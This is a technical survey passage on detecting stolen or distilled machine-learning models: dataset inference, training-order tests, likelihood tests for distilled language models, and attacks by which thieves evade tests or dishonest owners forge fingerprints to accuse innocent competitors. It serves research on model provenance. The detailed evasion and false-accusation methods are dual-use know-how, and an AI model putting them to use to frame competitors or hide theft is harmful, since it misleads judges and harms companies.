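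Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the training examples, so they are slightly further from it than new examples are. The difference is small compared with the natural variation between images, so membership inference, which means determining whether a model was trained on a single given example, is often little better than guessing. The owner can instead average the distance over many examples.

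Maini and colleagues analyzed how training data leaves a trace in a linear classifier with two classes. Each input has some features that determine its label and D features of pure noise with variance σ². The classifier's weights are a sum over its m training examples, so they contain some of each example's noise. This makes the average margin (proportional to the distance from the decision boundary) larger by Dσ² on training examples than on new ones. The best guess about whether a single example was in the training set is right with probability Φ(√(D/2m)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all m examples raises this to Φ(√(D/8)), which doesn't depend on m. With 50,000 examples and 900 noise features, a guess about one example is right about 54% of the time, while the averaged test is wrong about once in 10²⁶ tries.

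### How dataset inference works

Maini and colleagues estimate an image's distance from the suspect model's decision boundary with a procedure called Blind Walk. The owner picks a random direction, adds noise to the image in that direction for at most 50 steps, and records how far the image has moved when the suspect model's label changes. The owner repeats the walk 30 times per image to get 30 distances. The procedure only requires the API to return labels.

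The owner first does this on the source model, with private training images and with public images that the model has not seen. The owner then trains a small neural network, the confidence model, to tell the two groups apart by their distances. Next, the owner repeats the procedure on the suspect model with equal numbers of private and public images, and the confidence model scores the results. A t-test checks whether the two groups' average scores differ in the direction expected of a copy. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, the owner declares the suspect stolen. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

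Testing with 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries. Maini and colleagues also tried using the suspect model's weights, which a court might let the owner inspect, to find the nearest point on the boundary, but this generally did worse. They suspect that the typical distance to the boundary is more informative about training than the shortest distance.

The table gives approximate p-values for Blind Walk with ten private images.

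| How the suspect was made | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| New architecture trained on the owner's data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Distilled using the owner's data | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Distilled using synthetic images | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Extracted from labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Extracted from probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent model | 0.68 | 1 |

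The two extraction rows matter most to an API provider. Those surrogates were trained on the source model's outputs for up to 500,000 unlabelled images. The evidence against them is strong on CIFAR-10, but ten images aren't enough on CIFAR-100, where the surrogate trained on probabilities needed about 40 to reach the 1% level.

One surrogate was built by querying a house-number classifier with only random noise. It was still 90.2% accurate on real photographs, and dataset inference flagged it as a copy with a p-value of about 0.01.

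### Flagging models that share only data

For their ImageNet test, Maini and colleagues used three publicly available classifiers instead of extracting a model. They treated one as the victim's and tested the other two. With ten images, dataset inference flagged both at p-values of 0.001 or lower, although neither was a copy of the first and all three had simply been trained on ImageNet.

The researchers intended this as a simulation of data theft, and for that purpose the result is correct. But a provider who alleges extraction can't tell from a positive result whether a company copied the model or obtained the same images elsewhere. Partial overlap is enough to produce a positive result. When a house-number classifier's training data included 30% of the owner's private images, the p-value was 0.008, compared with 0.003 when it included all of them and 0.31 when it included none.

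The test is therefore useful only if the training data is private. It also requires the owner to send some of these private images to the suspect's operator, which may be unacceptable for medical records, even if 50 are enough for the test.

### The objection of Szyller and colleagues

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, argued that the test also flags companies whose data merely resembles the owner's. They began with the linear classifier. The reassuring formula above averages over the whole training set, but the owner reveals only k examples. With a threshold halfway between the two expected averages, the false positive rate is then

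1 − Φ(√(kD/8m))

For the earlier case of 50,000 examples and 900 noise features, revealing ten examples gives an error rate of 44%. The actual test requires a low p-value instead of using a halfway threshold, so this figure doesn't predict its error rate. Still, the theory gives little reason to trust a test with ten images.

In the original CIFAR-10 set-up, the owner's private data was the 50,000 training photographs and the public data was the 10,000 test photographs. The independent model was trained on those same test photographs. This probably made it look less like a stolen copy than a real competitor's model would, because it had seen the public images but not the private ones. It was also only 64% accurate.

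Szyller and colleagues therefore split the training photographs at random into two halves of 25,000. The owner trained on one half and an honest competitor on the other, and both models were 87% accurate. The test photographs still served as the public set. Using ten private images, dataset inference flagged the competitor's model with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ on CIFAR-10 and about 10⁻² on CIFAR-100. Revealing more images strengthened the false accusation. Giving the confidence model more data did not remove the false positives, nor did making it larger.

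Szyller and colleagues explain this by arguing that models trained on data from one distribution have similar margins on any given image, but that can't be the whole explanation. The competitor's model was trained on neither the owner's half nor the test photographs, so if the photographs were interchangeable, it should have produced similar results for both groups. The p-value of 10⁻⁸ is evidence that the groups differ in some way unrelated to theft. Perhaps the training and test photographs are less alike than they seem, or the procedure handles them differently. In either case, the t-test detected a real difference between the two groups, and the mistake was attributing it to copying.

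Szyller and colleagues also showed that a thief could evade Blind Walk through adversarial training, which deliberately increases the resistance to noise that the test measures. A model trained this way on the owner's stolen data had p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test did not flag it. Letting the owner take up to 200 steps per walk did not help. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. They argue that someone extracting a model through an API could do the same, but their experiment covers only stolen data.

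### The problem of a fair comparison set

Maini and colleagues gave feedback on the critique but do not appear to have published a reply. Maini, Papernot and other researchers later adapted the method to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which states the conditions more strictly. The private and comparison examples must come from the same distribution, so that a difference such as their date can't produce a positive result. The comparison set must also stay secret. Otherwise the developer of a suspect model could train on it too, and the gap between the two groups would disappear.

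These conditions are hard to meet or verify. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports a related test that made no errors when innocent models were trained on a different kind of data. When their data came from the same distribution as the owner's, the test wrongly flagged 2 of 20 in one set of trials and 3 of 20 in another. Liu and colleagues add that a dishonest owner could exploit dataset inference to make false claims.

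Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the difficulty lies in testing the null hypothesis that the suspect model did not train on the data in question. Measuring a test's false positive rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved in that case. Nobody can retrain a large language model to find out, and an existing set of "similar" examples is a doubtful substitute. The researchers recommend evidence based on a random choice by the owner, who could, for instance, insert one of many equally likely strings into the data. The owner can then compare the model's behavior on that string with its behavior on the unused ones.

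### A test based on the order of training examples

Most developers of language models already make a random choice of this kind when they shuffle the training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the shuffled order as evidence in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Later training examples partly overwrite a model's memory of earlier ones, much as new writing on a palimpsest, a reused parchment, leaves only traces of the older text. A model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training.

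The owner takes a random sample of training passages, looks up the position tᵢ at which the source model saw each passage xᵢ, and obtains the probability that the suspect model S gives it. The test statistic is

ρ(log S(xᵢ), tᵢ)

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. A suspect derived from the source should tend to give later passages higher probabilities. Some passages are easier to predict than others whatever the model, so the owner can first subtract the log-probability that a reference model gives each passage. This reduced the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

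### Why shuffling gives an exact p-value

Before the owner shuffles the data, every order is equally likely. If the suspect model is independent of the training run, its probabilities have no connection with the order that the shuffle happened to produce. The owner can therefore draw m further random orders, recompute the correlation for each, and see where the real one ranks:

p = (1 + number of random orders with a correlation at least as high) / (m + 1)

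Suppose the owner draws 999 random orders and ranks the real order among them. If the suspect model is independent, the real order is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. A first-place result therefore has a p-value of 0.001.

This argument holds regardless of what the data contains, how the suspect works or what else it trained on. A competitor that trained on all the same documents in its own random order is no more likely to be falsely accused than one that used none of them. The owner also doesn't need thousands of reference models to establish a low false positive rate.

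Obtaining a p-value of 10⁻⁸ from random orders would take about 100 million of them, so Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate it from the known distribution of the correlation instead. The test has to detect very small effects, since the correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.006 could easily arise by chance over 10,000 passages (p ≈ 0.27), but is very unlikely to do so over a million (p ≈ 10⁻⁹).

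### Results from querying the suspect

Kuditipudi and colleagues used the Pythia and OLMo model families, whose developers have published the training data and its order. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including some made by averaging the weights of several models. For Pythia they used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and for OLMo between one and five million. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who evaded detection this way would also have damaged the stolen model.

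Long further training did not erase the trace either. After one OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, a test for the order of its earlier data still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, using 64 million tokens of queries.

The order test gave p-values of at least 0.1 for all six models that had trained on neither version of Pythia's data. A harder case is a pair of 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models that trained separately on nearly the same text, one with duplicates removed. An earlier test, which counts how often two models produce the same next token, rated this pair as more alike (0.80) than one of them and its fine-tuned version (0.77). The order test told the pair apart. It also revealed a labelling error, since a 2.8-billion-parameter model supposedly trained on the version without duplicates matched the order of the other version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

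If the suspect's API returns only text, the owner can send the opening of a training passage and check whether the suspect's next token matches the passage. With three million 16-token openings from OLMo's data, one attempt per opening gave a p-value of 0.00016, and four attempts per opening gave about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for a small model.

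### Results from text alone

Sometimes the owner can't query the suspect model and has only text it has produced, such as the posts of a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches to this harder problem.

One test looks in a text for short runs of words that also occur in the training data, and checks whether they match late batches more often than early ones. For text from an unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After 10% more training, the p-value with 19.2 million tokens rose to 0.04. The test needs too much text to judge a single account, but it might help estimate how much of a platform's text comes from one model.

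The other approach needs far less text but more computing. The owner repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With tiny models that write children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The test lost its power once a thief had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as the original training run used. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values of 0.06 or higher. These p-values are approximate because exact ones would require many more retraining runs.

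### Common data, common weights or copied answers

A positive result from dataset inference is at best evidence that the suspect model and the owner's model share training data. Even that conclusion may be too strong, since *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that a model can appear to have trained on a particular record when it trained only on close variants of it.

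The order test gives evidence of a link to a training order, which is much more specific, but it doesn't prove common weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared separately trained Pythia models of four sizes with a single published order, and all four matched. When the order is public, as Pythia's is, anyone could produce the same match by training a model from scratch on it. If a company has kept its order secret, doing so would require a leak of the training data, so a match makes derivation from the company's model much more likely.

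It is unknown whether the test can catch a student model that learned only from a teacher's answers. Every derived model in the main experiments started from the base model's weights, and none was distilled through an API. A low p-value would still be valid evidence against such a student, because the guarantee covers every suspect that is independent of the training run. But the p-value might never be low, because the teacher's slightly better memorization of passages it saw late in training would have to affect its answers to unrelated prompts, and those answers would then have to make the student assign higher probability to the same passages.

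The signal is faint even in the teacher, and distillation seems to weaken memorization. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a distilled student could reproduce 0.07% of its training examples word for word, compared with 0.17% for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. If a provider runs the order test on a suspected student and finds nothing, that is therefore very weak evidence that the student wasn't distilled from the provider's model. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) also averages over many examples, but calibrates the test on students the owner has distilled for that purpose.

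## False accusations by a dishonest owner

The owner of the original model chooses the evidence of theft, and may want to damage a competitor or force it to pay a settlement. The methods described so far assume that the owner makes the fingerprint honestly and that only the operator of the suspect model has a reason to cheat. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest owner can prepare inputs that make independent models look stolen. Their false claims worked against six published schemes and a commercial service run by Amazon.

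### The accuser, the suspect and the judge

Liu and colleagues describe a dispute involving an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The accuser owns a source model and alleges that someone copied it. The suspect is the company or person who runs the suspect model. The judge decides the case by running both models on inputs that the accuser supplies. The judge can use the suspect model's ordinary API, so the suspect need not know about the test.

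The accuser's claim consists of a fingerprint and a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the accuser's identity, the source model and the fingerprint. The code doesn't reveal these inputs, but the accuser can't change them later without the judge noticing. The accuser posts the code somewhere that gives it a reliable date, such as a public bulletin board.

In a dispute, the accuser reveals the contents. The judge accepts the claim only if the contents fit the commitment and both models match the fingerprint at a rate above the threshold. If the suspect has also made a timestamped commitment, the accuser's must be earlier.

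### What a timestamp prevents

Without a timestamp on the fingerprint, a dishonest owner can easily make a false accusation. They can query the suspect model, find altered images that it and their own model get wrong in the same way, and claim that these images are a fingerprint made years earlier. They can even choose images that other independent models get right, so that only the suspect model appears to be a copy.

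A timestamped commitment to the fingerprint rules out the possibility that the accuser created it by querying the suspect's model, provided that model is newer than the commitment. If two parties both produce a fingerprint for the same model, the earlier one takes precedence.

A timestamp shows when the accuser made the evidence, but not how. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so an accuser can prepare images that fool almost any model for a task, commit to them with a timestamp, and wait for a competitor to release a model. The accuser doesn't need to know the future model's architecture or weights. Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser has data similar to the suspect's training data, so a company whose data is rare and private may be safer.

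Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes, 11 based on watermarks and five on fingerprints, and added timestamps to all of them to make their own attack as difficult as possible. Only one had explicitly called for timestamps. They knew of no existing model with a timestamped commitment, so a dishonest accuser today would usually have an easier task than they did.

### The step that a dishonest accuser leaves out

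The conferrable method looks for mistakes that the source model and its surrogates share but reference models don't make. The condition about reference models protects innocent companies, but the judge confirms only that the source model and the suspect model give the recorded wrong labels. The judge doesn't calculate conferrability scores, so an image that fools every model also passes, even though its score would be zero.

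An accuser can therefore skip the step in which an honest owner rejects images that fool reference models. Liu and colleagues went further by training independent models and favouring images that fooled those models too. The result still looks like an ordinary fingerprint, a set of slightly altered images paired with the wrong labels that the source model gives them. IPGuard and MetaV are vulnerable by the same argument, although Liu and colleagues did not test them.

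A dishonest owner can fool dataset inference, which measures how far the owner's private training images lie from the suspect model's decision boundary. The owner can alter those images beforehand so that they lie unusually far from the boundary of any model for the task. An independent model then appears to have been trained on them.

### Results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Rekognition

For both CIFAR-10 and ten classes from ImageNet, Liu and colleagues gave the accuser and the suspect separate halves of the data and different architectures. Each false fingerprint had 100 images, and no pixel changed by more than 16 levels on the 0–255 scale.

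They also tested Amazon Rekognition, a service that identifies features of faces in photographs, without knowing its architecture or training data. The accuser's model was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. In five sample images, Rekognition labeled the original face female with at least 99.8% confidence and the altered one male with at least 88.3% confidence.

The table shows how often the innocent model matched a false fingerprint made for the conferrable method. The thresholds come from honest fingerprints.

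| Innocent model | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

The extracted threshold is the lowest matching rate among real copies. So in all three tests, the innocent model matched the false fingerprint better than at least one real copy matched an honest fingerprint.

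The matching rate was even higher when the two models had the same architecture or the same training data. The accuser's model doesn't have to be very accurate. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75.0% accurate could exceed every scheme's mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy. Making the false fingerprint took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, after about three hours of training ten independent models.

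False claims exceeded the mixed threshold for all the other schemes tested, which were dataset inference and four watermarks. Liu and colleagues report that the extracted threshold stopped false claims for only one scheme, a watermark that hides its signal in ordinary-looking images. That threshold was 100% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a single non-matching image was enough to defeat the claim. On the face data it was only 56%, and the false claim against Rekognition succeeded.

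Their figures also show that a false accusation failed in one test of DAWN, a watermark for which the provider deliberately answers a few customer queries wrongly. In the CIFAR-10 test with different data and architectures, the innocent model matched 69.3% of the false evidence, below the 76% threshold for judging a model extracted.

Dataset inference gave Amazon's Rekognition a score of 0 out of 100 when the evidence was honest, which suggests that Amazon had not trained it on CelebA. The score rose to 99.9 when the evidence was dishonest.

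Two choices by Liu and colleagues affect the thresholds in the table. They trained five surrogates and five reference models for the conferrable method instead of 18 of each. Copies might match honest fingerprints from the full method more often, which would raise the extracted threshold, especially on ImageNet. Their "extracted" models also started from the source model's own weights and trained further on its labels. Surrogates trained from scratch would probably match less often, which would lower the threshold and make false claims easier.

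### The choice of threshold

The independent threshold is set by the highest-scoring independent model and favours the accuser, while the extracted threshold favours the suspect. The mixed threshold carries some risk of both false accusations and missed thefts.

Raising the threshold can't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, the judge would need a threshold of about 95% to reject the average false claim against the conferrable method, but would then also miss the real copy that matched 87%.

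A single threshold would not suit every claim, because the right value depends on the task. The mixed threshold for CIFAR-10, 57.5%, is higher than the extracted threshold for ImageNet, so a judge who used it for both would clear some stolen ImageNet models. To set a threshold in advance, the judge also has to do the accuser's work of training a source model and making an honest fingerprint for it.

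### Having the judge check or make the evidence

One remedy is to make the accuser prove that the evidence came from the correct procedure. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a computer ran a given program without the judge having to rerun it. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the source model, since an accuser could otherwise tamper with the model. Liu and colleagues think this would take far too much computation. For watermarks, such a proof can't show that the accuser chose the starting images honestly.

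In a less demanding check, the judge trains several independent models and runs the accuser's fingerprint test on them. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting the claim if the test flags all of these models as stolen. This rule catches a false fingerprint that flags every model, but it is too lenient towards one that flags many but not all. Suppose a false fingerprint flags half of all independent models, and the judge has trained five. The chance that it flags all five is about 3%, so the judge would accept it about 97% of the time. If the judge instead rejected any fingerprint that flagged even one of the five, this one would be rejected about 97% of the time.

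The accuser might also use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave, then design evidence that gets past them. Liu and colleagues therefore want the judge to limit disputes or charge for them. The check also depends on timestamps, because without them the accuser can make images that fool only the suspect's model.

Alternatively, the judge can make the fingerprint. The accuser commits only to the source model and hands it over if a dispute arises, so nobody makes a fingerprint that is never used. For the conferrable method, the judge would then have to train the surrogates and reference models. For watermarks, the judge would have to be involved much earlier, before the owner releases each model. The remedy fails for dataset inference because the accuser can tamper with the training data in advance, and for DAWN because its test inputs come from customers.

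The order test for language models has a similar weakness, because its p-value is exact only if the developer shuffled the training data at random. A dishonest developer could commit to an order that runs from passages most models predict poorly to passages they predict well, and many independent models would seem to match it. Subtracting a reference model's probabilities would reduce the effect, but a judge would also need evidence that the order was random.

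Suspects can partly protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the innocent model's matching rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, below the conferrable method's mixed threshold but still above its independent one. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and Liu and colleagues put the training time at 3 to 30 times the usual. An innocent company would have to accept these drawbacks before anyone had accused it.

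A dishonest owner can also manipulate some tests for language models. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, which compares features computed from two models' weights and a set of input tokens. By choosing the tokens, an accuser could make the unrelated models Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B look closely related without changing either. *iSeal* (2025) has the judge assign the test queries. It also requires the owner to use a secret key to plant a signal in the model during training, so it can't protect a model that is already on sale.

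### How FIT-Print ties the fingerprint to a target

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the owner keep choosing the images but restricts what counts as a match. The paper first shows that ModelDiff, Zest of LIME and Sample Correlation, which compare patterns in the models' outputs, are vulnerable to false claims. The accuser uses unusually easy images, which competent models classify correctly with high confidence, so the models' outputs look alike.

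On dog photographs, this reduced the average ModelDiff distance between the source and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models were now closer to the source than the copies were. Zest of LIME did better on flower photographs, where the average distance for independent models fell from 0.161 to 0.098 but stayed above the 0.072 for copies. Sample Correlation barely separated the two groups of dog classifiers even before the attack. An honest owner using Sample Correlation would choose photographs that the source model gets wrong, so a judge who checked for this could reject a dishonest owner's easy images.

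Shao and colleagues argue that false accusations are possible because these tests accept any outputs as long as the two models agree. With FIT-Print, the owner chooses a target in advance, such as a logo of 16 by 16 squares, where each square is one bit, either +1 or −1. The owner then alters a set of images until the source model's responses reproduce the 256 bits. A trusted third party registers the model, the images and the target with a timestamp.

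One version, FIT-ModelDiff, gets each bit from an original image xᵢ and a copy with a small alteration rᵢ. It computes

vᵢ = similarity(M(xᵢ + rᵢ), M(xᵢ)) − cos α

where M gives the model's class probabilities, the similarity is the cosine similarity, and cos α is about 0.92 in the main experiments. The bit is +1 if vᵢ is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. To encode a +1, the owner needs an alteration that leaves the model's output nearly unchanged. To encode a −1, the owner needs one that changes it substantially.

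The other version, FIT-LIME, divides an image into 256 regions and covers different combinations of them to estimate how much each region affects the model's uncertainty. The sign of each estimate gives one bit. In both versions, the owner includes modified copies of the source model in the search so that other copies are more likely to reproduce the target.

The verifier extracts the 256 bits from the suspect model and calculates the bit error rate, the share that differ from the target. To set the threshold τ for a target of k bits, Shao and colleagues require

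Σ C(k, d) · (1/2)ᵏ ≤ κ

where C(k, d) is the number of ways to choose d wrong bits out of k, the sum runs from d = 0 to the largest whole number not above τk, and κ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm. With 256 bits and κ set to one in a billion, the threshold is 0.316. A suspect model is flagged if it gets no more than 80 bits wrong.

### FIT-Print's results and remaining assumptions

Shao and colleagues tested 48 copies of four classifiers, two for dogs and two for flowers. Both versions of FIT-Print recognised every copy, including eight made by extraction, with a bit error rate of at most 0.227. With only eight extracted copies, the true detection rate for extraction could be as low as 69% at 95% confidence.

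Neither version falsely flagged an independent model in 144 comparisons, while Sample Correlation did so in 39.6% of them and IPGuard in 30.6%. The comparisons reused the same 48 models, because each source classifier was compared with copies of the other three, which served as the independent models. In two-thirds of the comparisons, the independent model was copied from a classifier for the other kind of photograph, which probably made it easier to tell apart from the source.

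To simulate a dishonest accuser, Shao and colleagues added independent models to the search and tried to make them reproduce the target too. The error rates for innocent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. The researchers' explanation is that adversarial examples aimed at a particular output transfer less well than those that can produce any wrong output. But in Liu and colleagues' ImageNet results, images aimed at a particular wrong label fooled the innocent model more often (87.6% of the time) than images that could produce any wrong label (72.6%). Getting an unknown model to reproduce most of 256 bits may still be much harder than getting it to output one label.

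The one-in-a-billion figure holds only if an independent model matches each bit with probability one half. A dishonest accuser would choose images to raise that probability. If it rose to 70%, an innocent model would get about 77 bits wrong on average, and the false claim would succeed about 69% of the time. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that FIT-Print resists false claims.

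The coin-toss assumption can fail even without an attack. When the suspect returned only labels, independent models had an average bit error rate of 0.369 with FIT-ModelDiff. If their bits had been coin tosses, nearly all of these models would have had rates between 0.44 and 0.56. The test still raised no false alarms, but the average independent model was only about 14 bits from the threshold.

This may be because a small alteration usually leaves an independent model's label unchanged, which produces a +1, so the model automatically matches most of the target's +1 bits. An accuser who registered a target of only +1 bits could use unaltered images to make every model match it, so the verifier would have to require a balanced mixture of bits. The three targets in the experiments were a tick, a drawing of a file and pen, and random noise.

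FIT-Print also needs a trusted registry, which doesn't yet exist. Shao and colleagues suggest that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could run one. They don't know whether the method would work on models whose outputs involve randomness, such as diffusion-based image generators.

### Honest errors caused by common data

An honest accuser can also be wrong, as Szyller and colleagues showed for dataset inference. *Holmes* (2025) reports similar errors, in which dataset inference flagged two models fine-tuned on different datasets as stolen from each other.

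When Liu and colleagues calculated thresholds for dataset inference on CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring independent model reached 90 on the 100-point scale, while the lowest-scoring copy reached only 72.8. No threshold could have separated the two groups, even with honest evidence. A dishonest owner who knows this can make a false accusation by running the test exactly as instructed.

Companies can easily end up with similar data. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two firms that buy synthetic regional financial data from a vendor that generates a separate dataset for each client from the same distribution. Firms that independently model the same narrow subject may also collect similar data.

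Having the judge generate the evidence would not prevent these errors, because the judge would follow the same procedure as an honest accuser. The judge would need reference models trained on data as similar as the two companies' datasets are, and may be unable to obtain such data. Testing against reference models trained on public data could reveal a fingerprint that fools every model, but could miss a resemblance between the two companies' models caused by a shared data vendor.

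*DistDNA* (2026), which fingerprints language models from their responses, recommends backing a serious accusation with documents or evidence from the model's weights, and giving the accused a way to contest the accusation. In the vendor example, the accused firm could produce its purchase records.

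## Likelihood tests for distilled language models

Similar training data is harder to avoid with language models, because developers draw on much of the same public web, which now contains a lot of text written by other companies' models. A distillation test has to distinguish a student deliberately trained on a provider's answers from a model that has merely seen similar text. Two tests from 2026 attempt this by measuring the probability a suspect model assigns to the teacher's answers.

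### Why matching answers fails for text

Unlike a classifier, a language model writes its answer one token at a time and usually picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so its answer to the same prompt varies. A model with a 90% chance of repeating each token of a recorded answer will reproduce a 20-token answer about 12% of the time and a 200-token answer about once in 1.4 billion tries, so even the source model would fail a test that required it to repeat its own answers.

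The owner could ask for one-word answers instead, but capable models agree on most of those, including many of the wrong ones.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* attributes the unreliability of many text-based tests to this randomness, which accumulates over more steps when a reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. The paper's method takes text from the suspect and computes each token's probability under the source model and several reference models. On three reasoning models, its AUC ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, while that of LLMmap, which learns to recognise models from their responses, ranged from 0.60 to 0.92. However, the suspects were modified copies, such as fine-tuned or merged models, not students trained on the source's answers. The black-box test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) is also meant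 for fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models.

### What a likelihood measures

Before it picks a token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone with access to these probabilities can feed the model a text that it did not write and look up the probability of each token in turn. The likelihood of the text is the product of these probabilities. Because the product shrinks as the text gets longer, researchers usually work with the average loss per token:

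ℓ(x, y) = −(1/L) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the text and L is the length of y in tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the likelihood is 0.0625 and the loss is about 0.92. A lower loss means the model gives the text a higher probability.

A likelihood test doesn't require the suspect model to generate text, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. Training a student model on a teacher's answers lowers the student's loss on those answers, and should also lower its loss on other text in the same style.

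### Comparing a suspect with its earlier checkpoint

A low loss on a teacher's answers is not enough to identify the teacher, because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the suspect from before the supposed distillation. For a prompt x and a candidate teacher's answer y, the score is

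score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

where R is the reference checkpoint and S is the suspect. The score is positive if the suspect gives the answer more probability than its earlier version did. Kuditipudi and colleagues made a similar correction in their order test.

The table shows a made-up example with two candidate teachers.

| | Teacher A's answers | Teacher B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint's loss | 0.42 | 1.00 |
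| Suspect's loss | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The suspect gives A's answers more probability than B's, but so did the earlier checkpoint. Only the loss on B's answers changed between the two versions, so the score suggests that the suspect was distilled from B.

Rawat and colleagues send public questions to every candidate teacher, cut the responses to 2,048 tokens so that length doesn't reveal the teacher, and score each response. They then try two rules for choosing a teacher. One is to pick the teacher with the highest average score. The other is to sort each teacher's scores, compare the teachers' best scores, then their second-best scores and so on, and pick the teacher that wins most often. They report whichever rule was more accurate, which is slightly generous, since someone investigating a real suspect would have to choose a rule beforehand.

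### Nineteen students and four candidate teachers

Rawat and colleagues tested the score on students whose teacher was known. They started with four small models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained copies of each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers to one of two sets of mostly mathematical questions. Training a copy for every combination produced 24 students, and they kept the 19 that did better than their starting model on two mathematics benchmarks. They added Gemma 3 27B as a fourth candidate teacher, although it had taught none of the students. They tested each student with the question set it had not trained on.

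The table shows how many students each measure assigned to the right teacher. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | 7 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Raw likelihood | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Likelihood relative to the checkpoint | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Raw likelihood identified the correct teacher for only 2 of 19 students, which is worse than guessing. Rawat and colleagues explain that it can favour teachers whose text is easy to predict, regardless of which model taught the student. Shared word sequences worked for Llama, probably because all its sampled mathematics answers had numbered step headings.

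For each of the three teachers, a 1.5-billion-parameter student could be matched to its teacher after training on only 32 examples. The score still assigned all 19 students correctly when the test questions were about programming instead of mathematics.

The likelihood test was less reliable when the teacher had answered in an unusual style, which a thief can easily arrange by adding formatting instructions to every query. Rawat and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 special formatting instructions, trained four students on the results, and then tested them with Llama's ordinary answers. The test identified the teacher for two of the four students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's own responses first, so that it would imitate their style, raised this to three.

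### Choosing the reference checkpoint

The score reflects every change between the reference checkpoint and the suspect, so the result depends on which checkpoint the investigator has. Rawat and colleagues tested four reference checkpoints on students that started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which had been trained to follow users' requests. When GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher, both instruction-tuned checkpoints gave 100% accuracy and both untuned ones gave 0%. With an untuned checkpoint, the score presumably also includes the effects of instruction tuning, which can hide the teacher's effect.

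A checkpoint from after the distillation also works badly. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that with such a checkpoint, the score identified the right teacher for 3 of 12 models instead of all 12.

An investigator may have no suitable checkpoint. Companies don't always publish earlier versions of their models, and a published version may already have learned from the same teacher.

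### Public models and hidden reasoning

Rawat and colleagues also tested seven public models whose teacher is known. Six are small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. Other researchers trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on reasoning that R1 had generated. Using the score, Rawat and colleagues picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven models with both question sets, although they didn't know the original prompts or how the developers had filtered the data.

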